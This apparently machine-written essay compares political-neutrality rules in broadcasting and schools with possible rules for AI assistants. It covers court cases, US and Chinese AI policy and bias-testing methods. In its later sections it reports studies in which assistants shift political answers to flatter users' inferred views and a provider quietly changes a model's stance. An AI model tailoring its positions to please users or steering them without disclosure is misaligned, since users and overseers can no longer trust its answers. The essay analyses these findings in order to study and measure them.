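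A parent who suspects a breach complains to the school first and can then go to the Department for Education. No regulator routinely publishes reasoned rulings on lessons, as Ofcom does on programmes. In *Getting politics out of the classroom*, the Conservative MP Neil O'Brien argues that schools break the law and nothing happens. One of his examples is a Coventry school's social media post that opposed a piece of legislation. Without published rulings, neither O'Brien, who relies on a few examples he chose himself, nor his opponents can show how common breaches are.

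Neutrality rules can also become advance approval rules. Chalkbeat's *Kindness matters … if legal agrees* describes a Michigan school district that banned "ideological or political materials" outside its curriculum, then sent teachers 32 approved phrases for classroom displays. Any other phrase may need up to four layers of review. The English duty, by contrast, leaves the first judgment to the school.

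English law treats religion differently from politics. Lichten (2018), in *Religion and politics*, points out that no political party could run a school even if it paid the entire cost, while churches run thousands of state-funded ones. Those schools may teach their faith as true. Parents who object have a right to withdraw their child from religious education and worship, and the law relies on that right for religion, whereas it regulates how politics is taught.

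### Germany's Beutelsbach consensus

German civics teachers follow three principles that no parliament enacted. In 1976 a state agency for civic education invited left-wing and conservative educators, who disagreed bitterly about the purpose of the subject, to a conference in Beutelsbach, near Stuttgart. The participants did not vote, but Hans-Georg Wehling, who kept the minutes, wrote down three points on which he thought everyone agreed. He put a question mark at the end of his title, "Konsens à la Beutelsbach?". The federal agency for civic education, the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (2016), has reprinted his text.

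The first principle forbids teachers to overwhelm pupils, that is, to catch them off guard in any way to make them adopt a desirable opinion before they can form their own. The second is that teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. *The Beutelsbach Consensus* (2020) treats this second principle as the central one. The third is that pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways of influencing it.

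In a lesson on the minimum wage, then, a teacher would present the views of economists who expect a higher rate to reduce employment and of economists who don't. She would not mark a pupil down for disagreeing with her. A boy who works weekends in a bakery would also work out how a higher rate would affect him and whom he could lobby about it. English law has no equivalent of this last step.

The consensus has authority because the profession accepts it, and that acceptance spread to the former East Germany after reunification. But no official body interprets it, and politicians can claim it for their own purposes. In 2018 the Hamburg branch of the AfD opened a website where pupils could report teachers who criticized the party, and justified it by appealing to neutrality. The principles require teachers to present real political disagreements, including the AfD's positions, but they do not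 protect a party from criticism or make human dignity an open question.

### Religious doctrine in American science lessons

The United States has no national rule like sections 406 and 407, but its Constitution forbids the government from establishing a religion. Courts have used this ban to keep religious doctrine out of science lessons.

Arkansas voters approved a law in 1928 that banned public schools from teaching that humans descended from other animals. Susan Epperson, a biology teacher, challenged it, and in *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968) the Supreme Court struck it down because a state may not fit its teaching to the beliefs of a particular religious group. Louisiana later required balance instead of a ban, so schools that taught evolution also had to teach "creation science". In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987) the Court struck down that law too because its purpose was to advance a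 religious belief.

In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, ordered staff to tell biology pupils that evolution had gaps and to point them to a book on intelligent design, the idea that living things show signs of a designer. After a six-week trial, federal judge John Jones ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005) that intelligent design was religious and not science. Voters had already replaced the eight board members who stood for re-election that November. The new board did not appeal, so the ruling formally covers only that district.

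The Louisiana law shows why a duty of balance needs some test of which disputes are real. Without one, a legislature can use the duty to give a doctrine undeserved scientific standing. These rulings still allow schools to teach about religion in history or literature, so they do little to limit the emphasis on the Bible in the new Texas standards. They may also be less secure than they look, because *Edwards* relied on a test of government purpose that the Supreme Court rejected in 2022, in a case about a football coach who prayed on the field.

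### How a teacher decides that a question is controversial

Philosophers of education have proposed three tests for whether a question is controversial. Under the *behavioural criterion*, a question is controversial if many people disagree about it. Robert Dearden rejected this test in 1981 because people may disagree out of ignorance, and if enough of them did, a teacher could be forced to present a settled fact as open. He proposed an *epistemic criterion*, under which a question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Michael Hand has since defended this test, arguing that schools should teach children to believe things in proportion to the evidence and arguments for them.

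Diana Hess, an American researcher who studied classroom discussions of politics, gave more weight to the *political criterion* of whether a policy question is under active public debate. She and Paula McAvoy looked for questions that appear on ballots and in courts, legislatures and party platforms, because schools prepare pupils to take part in those debates.

Suppose a teacher in Maryland wants to discuss whether same-sex marriage should be legal. The question is controversial by the behavioural criterion, since roughly three in ten Americans still oppose same-sex marriage. Hand would probably call it settled, because he argued in 2007 that the arguments against the moral acceptability of homosexuality fail and that teachers should say so. The answer under the political criterion changes over time. About 52 percent of Maryland voters approved same-sex marriage in a 2012 referendum, so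 a teacher that autumn should have treated the question as open. The Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide in 2015, and by 2022 the question was much closer to settled as policy, although the moral arguments had hardly changed.

The behavioural criterion gives power to any sizeable minority, the political one to whoever can get a question onto a ballot, and Hand's epistemic criterion to people who assess arguments. Hand's works well for evolution but less well for marriage, where a Catholic philosopher and a secular one may each find the other's premises unreasonable. A sensible division would use the epistemic criterion for facts and the political one for public policy, which is roughly what Hess did. The Beutelsbach principle refers to both scholarship and politics, but gives no guidance for teachers when scholars agree and politicians don't.

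A teacher can avoid some of the difficulty by separating three questions. Whether two men can legally marry in Maryland is a factual question, whether the law should allow it is a political one, and whether God approves is a religious one that a public school need not answer. Montgomery County, Maryland, found that these distinctions are hard to maintain with five-year-olds.

### Rights against a majority

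In 1922 Oregon voters passed a law, backed by the Ku Klux Klan, that required nearly all children between 8 and 16 to attend public schools. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), protecting parents' right to choose a private school. States could still inspect private schools and require them to teach subjects essential to citizenship.

In 1942, West Virginia's board of education ordered pupils to salute the flag and expelled those who refused, including Jehovah's Witnesses, who regarded the flag as a forbidden image. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) that a school may not compel anyone to profess a belief. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". He rested the decision on freedom of speech, so it protects an atheist or a pacifist as well as a Witness. Schools could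 still explain the salute and hold the ceremony while objectors stayed silent.

*Barnette* protects pupils from having to say something, and *Pierce* protects families who can afford private school. Neither case helped a parent who used the public schools and objected to what her child would hear there.

### The Montgomery County storybooks

In 2022 Montgomery County's public schools, which had about 160,000 pupils, added five storybooks with gay or transgender characters to English lessons from kindergarten to fifth grade. In *Prince & Knight*, for example, a prince falls in love with a knight, and the whole kingdom celebrates their wedding. At first, schools told parents when teachers would use the books and let them have their children excused. The elected school board ended this in March 2023, saying that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes and that children who saw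 classmates walk out could feel stigmatized. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued.

The parents won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Justice Samuel Alito relied on a 1972 case that had let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. He held that a school burdens parents' religious freedom when it requires instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. Courts must consider the children's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses pupils to conform. A school that imposes such a burden needs a reason of the highest importance and a narrowly drawn policy. The school board failed this test partly because it already let pupils miss other lessons, such as sex education.

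Alito also rejected the suggestion that these parents could educate their children elsewhere. School is compulsory, and one mother who withdrew her disabled daughter expected to pay at least $25,000 a year to replace what the public school had provided. The Court ordered that, while the case continued, the board warn the parents before using the five books or similar ones and excuse their children.

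Alito called the books "unmistakably normative", and his reading of *Prince & Knight* relied on the cheering crowd. He reasoned that if everyone in the kingdom is happy about the wedding, a young child is likely to conclude that it must be good. This is a claim about what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. A radio drama changed such expectations in Paluck's Rwandan experiment, but her listeners followed it for a year, and nobody measured how these storybooks affected the children who heard them.

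In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that hearing an idea is different from having to profess it, and that *Barnette* had allowed schools to expose pupils to ideas. She thought the majority's rule had no natural limit, because a picture book about women scientists could also contradict a family's religion. Much of the dispute concerned a guidance document for teachers. Alito quoted its suggestion that a teacher call a child's comment "hurtful". Sotomayor replied that he had left out part of the child's imagined remark, which began "That's weird", and that other suggested answers told pupils they did not have to change their beliefs.

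Her best point is that the Court's order reaches further than the evidence of pressure on pupils, because it covers reading the books aloud without comment. If the problem was what teachers might say, the Court could have let parents opt out of those statements. The majority has a fair reply about age, since a kindergartner cannot easily tell a story about a wedding from an instruction to approve of it.

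Sotomayor also thought local democracy had been working. Voters had replaced three of the board's seven members, and the schools had dropped two of the seven books to which parents first objected. The parents had not used the district's procedure for challenging books. But an election held three years into a child's schooling comes late for that child. The new members also had not restored pupils' right to leave the lessons.

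### Schools since the ruling

The case ended in February 2026 with a settlement in which the board agreed to pay $1.5 million and, under a permanent injunction, to give notice before lessons on family life and sexuality and let parents excuse their children (Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Montgomery County forced to pay religious families $1.5 million* (2026)). In March the Supreme Court applied the ruling beyond lessons. It voted six to three to temporarily block a California policy under which schools did not tell parents about a child's change of gender identity. Justice Elena Kagan objected to deciding such a complex question on an emergency application, according to Colorado Politics' *Supreme Court hands California parents win over secret gender transition policy* (2026).

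Few families used the new right in its first months. The Banner's *These are the books families opted out of after Supreme Court fight* found that 56 families in Montgomery County, whose schools had more than 156,000 pupils, asked to opt out between September and December 2025. If each had one child at school, that is about one pupil in 2,800. These figures don't show the "chaos" Sotomayor had predicted, but they cover one semester in one district and leave out how much work each request caused and whether teachers used the books less.

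Parents' requests reached well beyond the five storybooks, to *Anne Frank's Tales from the Secret Annex*, a picture book about a girl's hijab, and a collection of Greek myths. Some parents at different schools submitted near-identical lists, presumably from a shared source. Compliance elsewhere may be uneven. In *Mormon parents fight woke school district over alleged LGBTQ propaganda in California*, MacKinnon (2026) reports a couple's allegation that the Sunnyvale district refused them an opt-out despite the ruling.

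Sotomayor also predicted that schools would drop disputed material to avoid the expense of notices, alternative lessons and lawsuits. The fairness doctrine gave broadcasters a similar incentive to avoid controversial subjects. If enough schools drop the material, a few parents end up deciding what everyone's children read.

It is too early to tell whether schools are responding as Sotomayor predicted. Texas and Florida accounted for 95 percent of the bans of 2025–26, according to The Advocate's *Public schools banned a record 12,000 books this year* (2026), but officials there had other reasons to remove books. The Katy district in Texas cited two state laws when it removed 142 titles in January, according to The Progressive's *The Problem with Banning Books in Schools* (2026). In April, an appeals court let Iowa enforce its law against teaching on gender identity and sexual orientation up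 to sixth grade (IBTimes UK's *Iowa Can Ban Certain Books and Restrict LGBTQ Education in K-6 Schools* (2026)). Legislatures made those decisions for every pupil. Testing Sotomayor's prediction would require comparing reading lists before and after the ruling in districts where no such law applies.

### What withdrawal can justify

A right of withdrawal is a good answer to parents who object to a lesson. They can keep their children out of it without winning an election or convincing anyone that they are right, and other families still get the lesson they voted for. Asma Uddin (2025) defends *Mahmoud* on these grounds, arguing that the ruling leaves the books in the school and lets families opt out of otherwise compulsory moral instruction.

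The right to opt out does little for parents unless they know about the lesson in advance and can opt out without penalty. Montgomery County cancelled its original opt-out policy when requests became numerous, which is when a school has most reason to reconsider what it is teaching. Some of those requests were not religious, but the constitutional right protects only religious objections, so *Mahmoud* does not help a secular parent who dislikes the books. Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor’s Unanswered Questions* (2026) reports that the law professor Joe Dunman lists the Court's decision to base the right on religious freedom alone among the questions it left unanswered.

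Even a well-designed right to withdraw from lessons protects only the child who leaves. If 28 pupils in a class of 30 learn to regard a wedding between two men as happy and ordinary, the two who left will grow up among them. They may keep their parents' view of marriage, but their idea of what others approve of will probably come from the 28. Withdrawals also affect other people. A boy with two fathers has a strong interest in what his classmates learn about families, but he has no say in whether they stay for the lesson. A neighbour without children, who will live among all these pupils once they are adults, has no say either.

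Under English law, parents can ask to withdraw a child from sex education, but not from relationships education. Relationships education covers friendship, respect and different kinds of family, so requiring it protects the people the child will meet. As pupils approach 16, they can choose to receive sex education even if their parents object, which protects them from a decision made on their behalf.

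Withdrawal can also weaken the pressure to improve a curriculum. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that people who can easily leave an organization have less reason to stay and complain. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition when Montgomery County ended its opt-outs. Had the opt-outs continued, many would probably have filled in an opt-out form instead, and the board would have heard less about what they thought of the books.

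In November 2025 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that parents' right to withdraw their children from religious education does not make up for one-sided teaching. The case concerned a Belfast primary school that taught Christianity as true, which breached a human-rights requirement that religious education be objective, critical and pluralistic. A lower court had excused the breach because parents could withdraw their children. The Supreme Court disagreed because withdrawal could single out a young child and put an undue burden on parents. Northern Ireland therefore has to change the lessons themselves, including for children whose parents never complained.

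## How a personalized assistant differs from a broadcast or a lesson

The judges in the Belfast case could assess the school's religious teaching because every child in the class received the same lessons. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each user, often with some information about that user, so a court or regulator has no common set of answers to examine.

### One moral question, handled three ways

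One example is the question of whether it is wrong to eat meat. In November 2019 BBC1 broadcast *Meat: A Threat to Our Planet?*, a documentary whose presenter said she had stopped eating red meat since filming it. The farmers' union NFU complained to the BBC, then went to Ofcom when the BBC was slow to reply. Farmers Weekly's *BBC pulls meat documentary from iPlayer after NFU complaint* reports that the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit found the analysis partial because it relied almost entirely on intensive farming and had little bearing on the choices open to British consumers. The BBC removed the film from its streaming service. NFU Cymru's *NFU complaint to BBC on impartiality breach upheld* reports that farmers waited ten months for the BBC to admit the fault. The ruling concerned environmental evidence rather than whether killing animals is wrong, but everyone involved was arguing about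 the same film.

A German teacher who raised the question in a civics class would follow the Beutelsbach principles and present it as controversial. All 30 pupils would hear the same arguments and one another's views. A girl from a pig farm might learn that a third of the class disapproves of her father's work, which would change her idea of what other people think. A parent who objected could ask for the worksheet and take it to the head teacher.

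Suppose a thousand people use the same assistant in one afternoon, and meat comes up in every conversation. A student asks whether eating meat is ethical and gets a survey of the arguments. A dairy farmer gets a warmer account of livestock farming because the assistant has stored his earlier questions about milk prices. A wowho once mentioned giving up meat gets encouragement. Another user objects that mussels probably feel no pain, and the assistant revises its answer. Most of the thousand never ask about ethics. They ask for a week of cheap dinners, and the assistant suggests either chicken or lentils for five of them.

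The dinner plans might affect norms more than the answer to the student. Globo's serials seem to have influenced family size without addressing it directly, and years of meal plans without meat could similarly change what people consider an ordinary dinner. This is conjecture, but a rule about moral arguments would not cover that kind of influence.

The assistant's provider may also be in another country, and it uses no frequency that a state has to allocate. Each difference weakens some mechanisms but not others.

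| How an assistant differs | Mechanism this weakens | Mechanism this leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| No common text | Textbook approval; rulings on a particular programme | Rules on how the provider trains and instructs the model |
| No public record | Complaints by people outside the conversation | Tests in which outsiders question the assistant |
| The user asks and can argue back | Protections for a captive audience | Duties of accuracy |
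| Memory and adaptation | Balance across a series of programmes | Comparison of answers to matched users |
| Values inside practical help | Duties limited to controversial subjects; withdrawal from a lesson | Reviews of many answers on one subject |
| Private conversations | Monitoring by regulators and campaigners | A user's own complaint |
| A provider in another country | Elected boards; public appointments | Conditions on offering the service locally |
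| No spectrum to allocate | Public-interest obligations in exchange for a frequency | Obligations with another basis, such as protecting children |

The lack of a public record most hurts people who were not part of the conversation. A user can save her own conversation and complain about it, but a farmer who suspects that assistants are turning people against beef has no conversation to send to a regulator, even though his neighbours' change of opinion affects his income. Providers could not solve this by publishing conversations, because people tell assistants about private matters such as their illnesses and marriages.

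A user can argue with an assistant, which is an advantage over a documentary that can't respond to a viewer's objection. This also supports the view that persuasion needs no authorization as long as the listener can say no. But arguing back only helps someone who has noticed a claim to dispute, and a person reading a shopping list written by an assistant probably hasn't. Broadcasting's balance rules don't cover such a list either, because they apply to controversial issues. The FCC made an exception when it applied the fairness doctrine to cigarette advertising, but it later stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

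An elected school board answers to local voters, but a California company that runs an assistant is not accountable in the same way to a user in Nairobi. She cannot vote for the legislators who regulate the company. Her government could block the assistant, much as Ofcom revoked RT's licence, but she would then lose its practical help as well.

### Whether the policy is the counterpart of the schedule

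A supporter of broadcasting rules can reply that the thousand answers are less varied than they look, because they all come from one model, which one company trained to follow one set of rules. Similarly, a channel is responsible for its whole schedule, even though each viewer sees only a few hours of it. On this view, a public body should authorize and supervise the policy that produces the answers, even if no two users read the same text.

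Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives this idea an exact form by writing an assistant's policy as

π(*e*, *s*, τ | *u*, *t*)

Here *t* is the topic and *u* is the political identity that the assistant infers from the conversation. Given *t* and *u*, the policy π governs whether the assistant takes a position (*e*, for engagement), which position it takes (*s*, for stance), and what it conveys in other ways, such as how it words a refusal (τ, for transmission). A newspaper's editorial policy is the limiting case in which *u* makes no difference, because every reader gets the same text.

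The reply does identify something a company can be responsible for. But anyone can check a channel's published schedule, while outsiders have to discover much of an assistant's policy by experiment, because the published rules leave gaps and training can produce behaviour that nobody wrote into them. Timoneda found, for example, that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness explains how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

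### How far answers vary with the user

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations between six systems and scripted users who were identical except for their politics. Each user revealed a view over several turns, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, though not always the position those users held, and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. xAI's Grok 4.3 refused most of the time, and the answers it did give averaged about 4 for strongly liberal users and almost 0 for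 strongly conservative ones.

The systems gave much more consistent answers on settled questions. Four of the six told climate sceptics nearly the same thing as they told people who accepted the science, and all six condemned Nazism to every user. All six changed their opinion of pineapple on pizza to suit the user, so an inability to adapt does not explain their consistency elsewhere.

Two of the tested models also scored the answers, but the results held with either model's scores alone, and a human coder broadly agreed. The figures for Claude and Grok are less certain because they rest on the few answers in which those models took a position. Timoneda tested the commercial models through their developers' APIs, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

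The comparison with a schedule works well for climate change, where one answer is a good guide to the rest. On abortion, the policy also determines which users hear which answer, and an average score hides this. A system could refuse everyone, give everyone a balanced answer, or agree with each user's side, and average 5 in every case. This matters for any duty of balance. Under the fairness doctrine, a station could air opposing views in separate programmes, and a regular listener had a chance of hearing both. An assistant that agreed with liberals in some conversations and conservatives in others would be balanced across its users, but each user might hear only their own side.

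A provider can also change the policy without telling anyone. In February 2026 Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but by July Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. If refusals count as neutral, the average moved only from 5.1 to 4.7. Timoneda could detect the change only because the earlier conversations still existed.

Users don't have to express an opinion to get a tailored answer. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile based on one of nine types of American voter and asked them to comment on invented news about 450 policy dilemmas. All 13 shifted towards the politics they associated with the profile. On a 20-point scale, the gap between the shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning profiles was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. Kimi shifted to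 the right even when a user with a conservative profile had just argued for a left-wing position, so it was responding to the group's usual politics instead of the user's own.

When the models had only a user's profile, their answers contained fewer obvious distortions than when the user stated an opinion, so the slant could be harder to notice. But Fu and colleagues told the models that they were writing for that particular user, which may have encouraged more tailoring than a passing remark would.

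Evidence is mixed on whether an assistant applies what it infers about someone's politics to new subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's reasoning and vocabulary matched a user's inferred politics even on topics the user had not raised, though the study used only eight questions and compared the answers qualitatively. Timoneda asked about gun control after the conversations on abortion, and only Grok's answers followed the user's politics.

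An assistant that adapts to a user can also misjudge what the user's own group thinks. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that naming a country in the prompt generally changed answers to survey questions about values more than changing the language did, but didn't always bring them closer to the answers people in that country give. A user in Lagos might therefore get a mistaken idea of what her neighbours think. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that practical advice varies too. Two older models, Llama3 and Qwen3, changed their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender in every application tested, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. In some applications, the answers changed on more than half the questions.

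The dairy farmer's answer depended on stored memory, and most of the evidence on stored memory concerns agreement in general or matters of fact. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed more with a user when they had a memory profile of that user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with separate memory systems were more likely to go along with a user's factual misconceptions than models that reread earlier chats, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember.

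*OP-Bench* (2026) uses the term *value-level sycophancy* for an assistant that takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas regardless of the circumstances. This is harder to measure than agreement with a factual mistake. *PersistBench* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy using questions that call for a neutral, factual answer, and the ethics of meat has no agreed answer of that kind.

### Pacifica and Reno

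American courts have already had to decide how far a new medium resembles broadcasting. One afternoon in October 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played the comedian George Carlin's 12-minute monologue about swear words. A man who heard it while driving with his young son complained. The FCC found the broadcast indecent and added its order to the station's licence file, but imposed no penalty. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC by five votes to four.

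Justice John Paul Stevens gave two main reasons for allowing tighter control of broadcasting than of other media. The first was that broadcasts reach people in their homes, and a warning at the start cannot fully protect listeners because they constantly tune in and out. He compared telling an offended listener to switch off with telling an assault victim to run away after the first blow. The second was that broadcasting is uniquely accessible to children, including those too young to read. Stevens stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not cover, for example, a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher.

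In 1996 Congress made it a crime to knowingly send indecent material to minors over the internet. The US Supreme Court struck down this ban in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens. The Court had earlier justified regulating broadcasting by the long history of such regulation, the scarcity of frequencies and the medium's "invasive" nature, and Stevens found none of these online. He relied on findings that users had to take several deliberate steps to reach material, usually saw a title or description first, and seldom came across sexual content by accident, and there was also no central point from which anyone could block a website.

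A user who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat fits the *Reno* description. She chose to ask, and her conversation is more like the cab driver's than Carlin's monologue. A user who wants a dinner plan fits it less well. She deliberately sought a recipe, not a view about animals, and like a listener who has just tuned in, she had no warning, such as a title, that the answer might contain one. Still, being offered a lentil recipe is hardly comparable to an assault.

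*Reno* also described a medium in which thousands of individuals and small groups could publish. Few organizations can build a leading assistant, and a provider can change the answers of all its users at once. *Pacifica* does not help with this concentration of control, because its reasons concerned intrusion and children, not the number of speakers. *Reno* therefore describes how an adult reaches an assistant better than *Pacifica* does, but it is a poor guide to who controls one. Both cases concerned indecent language, which American law protects much less strongly than moral and political opinions.

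### Children and schools

Children fit the *Reno* description less well than they did in 1997. The trial court found that a child needed some ability to read to use the internet alone, and an assistant that talks removes that obstacle. The court also found no effective way to tell the age of someone in a chat room. A system that can infer a user's politics from a conversation might also guess that the user is a child, and answer differently without restricting adults. The FCC had a similar aim when it tried to keep indecent language off the air when children were likely to be listening. The system would sometimes guess wrong, so parents would need a way to correct it. The Supreme Court objected to the 1996 law partly because it did not let parents consent to their children's use of restricted material.

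When a school requires pupils to use an assistant, they are again a captive audience, because they can't switch to a competitor for an assignment the way an adult who dislikes the assistant's answers can. However, the school is now an intermediary between the provider and the child, and it has existing duties that can be enforced. An English school that must offer a balanced presentation of political issues could hardly escape that duty by having software explain them.

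A school can also provide some of what private use lacks by turning off memory, keeping conversations for teachers to review, and choosing the assistant through a procedure open to parents. Pupils might still get different answers to the same question, but a teacher could put two of them on the board and have the class compare them. However, a pupil who knows that her teacher may read her conversations will be less willing to ask about something private.

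A right of withdrawal would work less well with an assistant than with a storybook. Montgomery County can notify parents before a lesson on family life because the teacher knows when she will give it. Nobody can predict when an assistant helping with an essay will describe a family with two fathers. A parent who objects would have to keep the child off the assistant altogether, and if most schoolwork depends on it, that comes close to withdrawing the child from the school.

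## Licensing and balance duties applied to AI assistants

Two governments already set conditions on the political content of language models. The United States does so mainly by specifying what its agencies may buy, while China decides which models companies may offer to the public.

### The American procurement order

In July 2025 Donald Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, bars a model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.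 Read literally, that exception might let an openly partisan assistant qualify, whereas British broadcasters cannot excuse slanted news by admitting the slant. However, the order also asks for "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must at least collect a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training or testing, guidance for users, and an address for reporting biased answers. For more sensitive uses, they can ask for the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. They can also ask for the results of bias tests and for any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract, and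 under the order the vendor pays for removing the system.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, drafted a contract clause that repeated the neutrality principle, including its reference to diversity programmes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The final version in October omitted most of that wording. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

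Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that the changes showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The Pentagon kept both principles. Its guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

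Among broadcasting rules, the order most resembles the public-interest obligation, because under both a company that fails a vague test can lose something valuable. However, a vendor can still serve everyone else after losing a federal contract, whereas a station that loses its licence goes off the air. Outsiders also have no standing under the order, which states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, and the reporting procedures are for agency staff.

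The conditions could still affect the assistants the public uses. If a separate government model is expensive to train, a company may give everybody the version that satisfies the government. Trump encouraged this when he signed the order, urging all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

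The order itself isn't neutral, since it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model biased. Researchers disagree about how much unconscious bias explains, and a truthful model would have to discuss that disagreement. A vendor worried about violating the order might train its model to avoid the subject.

### Registration in China

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public on the mainland. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so.

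A technical standard set numerical thresholds for these duties. The 2024 version requires developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They must also keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers they sample must pass. Two further sets contain at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent in the other, which includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes.

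Officials also question the models directly. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that many of the questions were political, and that one company failed on its first attempt, received no clear explanation, and had to guess what to change.

China's approval regime for AI assistants resembles broadcast licensing because a provider needs official acceptance before it can reach the public. But the FCC may not censor programmes, and Ofcom judges them only after they air. Japan's textbook screening is a closer match, although its examiners can read the whole book, while Chinese officials can only sample what a model might write and so approve its likely behaviour. The Chinese regime also does not require balance on the political system. An assistant must not avoid the subject altogether, but it also must not present the case for replacing one-party rule.

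### A duty to raise controversial issues

The fairness doctrine's duty to cover controversial issues fits an AI assistant badly because the user chooses the subject. Someone who asks for five cheap dinners doesn't want a paragraph on the ethics of meat, and the GSA might well count that paragraph as unsolicited ideological content if the assistant were used in a federal office.

A weaker version would require an assistant not to dodge controversial questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, came close to this in July 2026, when it proposed to treat undisclosed "steering" as deception. In its draft, the FTC assumes that people generally expect an assistant to try to answer accurately, so a company may be breaking the law if it configures the assistant to serve some other aim without clearly telling them. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues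 Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, such aims include avoiding controversial topics as well as promoting an ideology.

A company whose assistant always changed the subject when users raised abortion might therefore have to disclose this prominently, though it would not have to make the assistant discuss abortion. Proving a breach would be difficult because, as PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out, the FTC has no test to separate deliberate steering from an honest mistake. The agency had not adopted the statement when comments closed at the end of July, and gave no date for a decision.

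### How a paired-prompt test works

The fairness doctrine's duty to give contrasting views is easier to apply to an assistant than to a broadcaster, because a tester can ask for both sides of an issue and compare the results. The OMB guidance lists these "prompt pairs" as an example of a bias test. A typical test has five steps.

1. The tester picks an issue on which there are two serious sides, such as whether voters should have to show photo identification.
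2. She writes two requests that differ only in the side they take. One asks for a persuasive essay in favour of the requirement, and the other for a persuasive essay against it.
3. She sends each request in a fresh conversation with memory turned off and the same settings. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, she should repeat this.
4. A grader, either a person or another language model, reads the two answers together. Did the assistant refuse one request? Is one essay longer, better argued or more willing? Does each essay acknowledge the opposing case?
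5. The tester repeats the procedure on many issues and calculates the share of pairs in which the assistant treated both sides equally well.

All three comparisons are necessary. An assistant that refuses every political request treats both sides equally but is useless, so a tester has to report refusals separately. The overall percentage also does not show the direction of any bias. If 10 pairs in 100 are uneven, an assistant that favours the left in all 10 gets the same score as one that favours each side in five.

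Choosing which issues to test requires deciding which questions are settled, a judgment that also troubled broadcasters and teachers. A test that rewarded models for writing equally good essays for and against a link between vaccines and autism would push them towards false balance.

### The developers' results and an independent check

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides equally well in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96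 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

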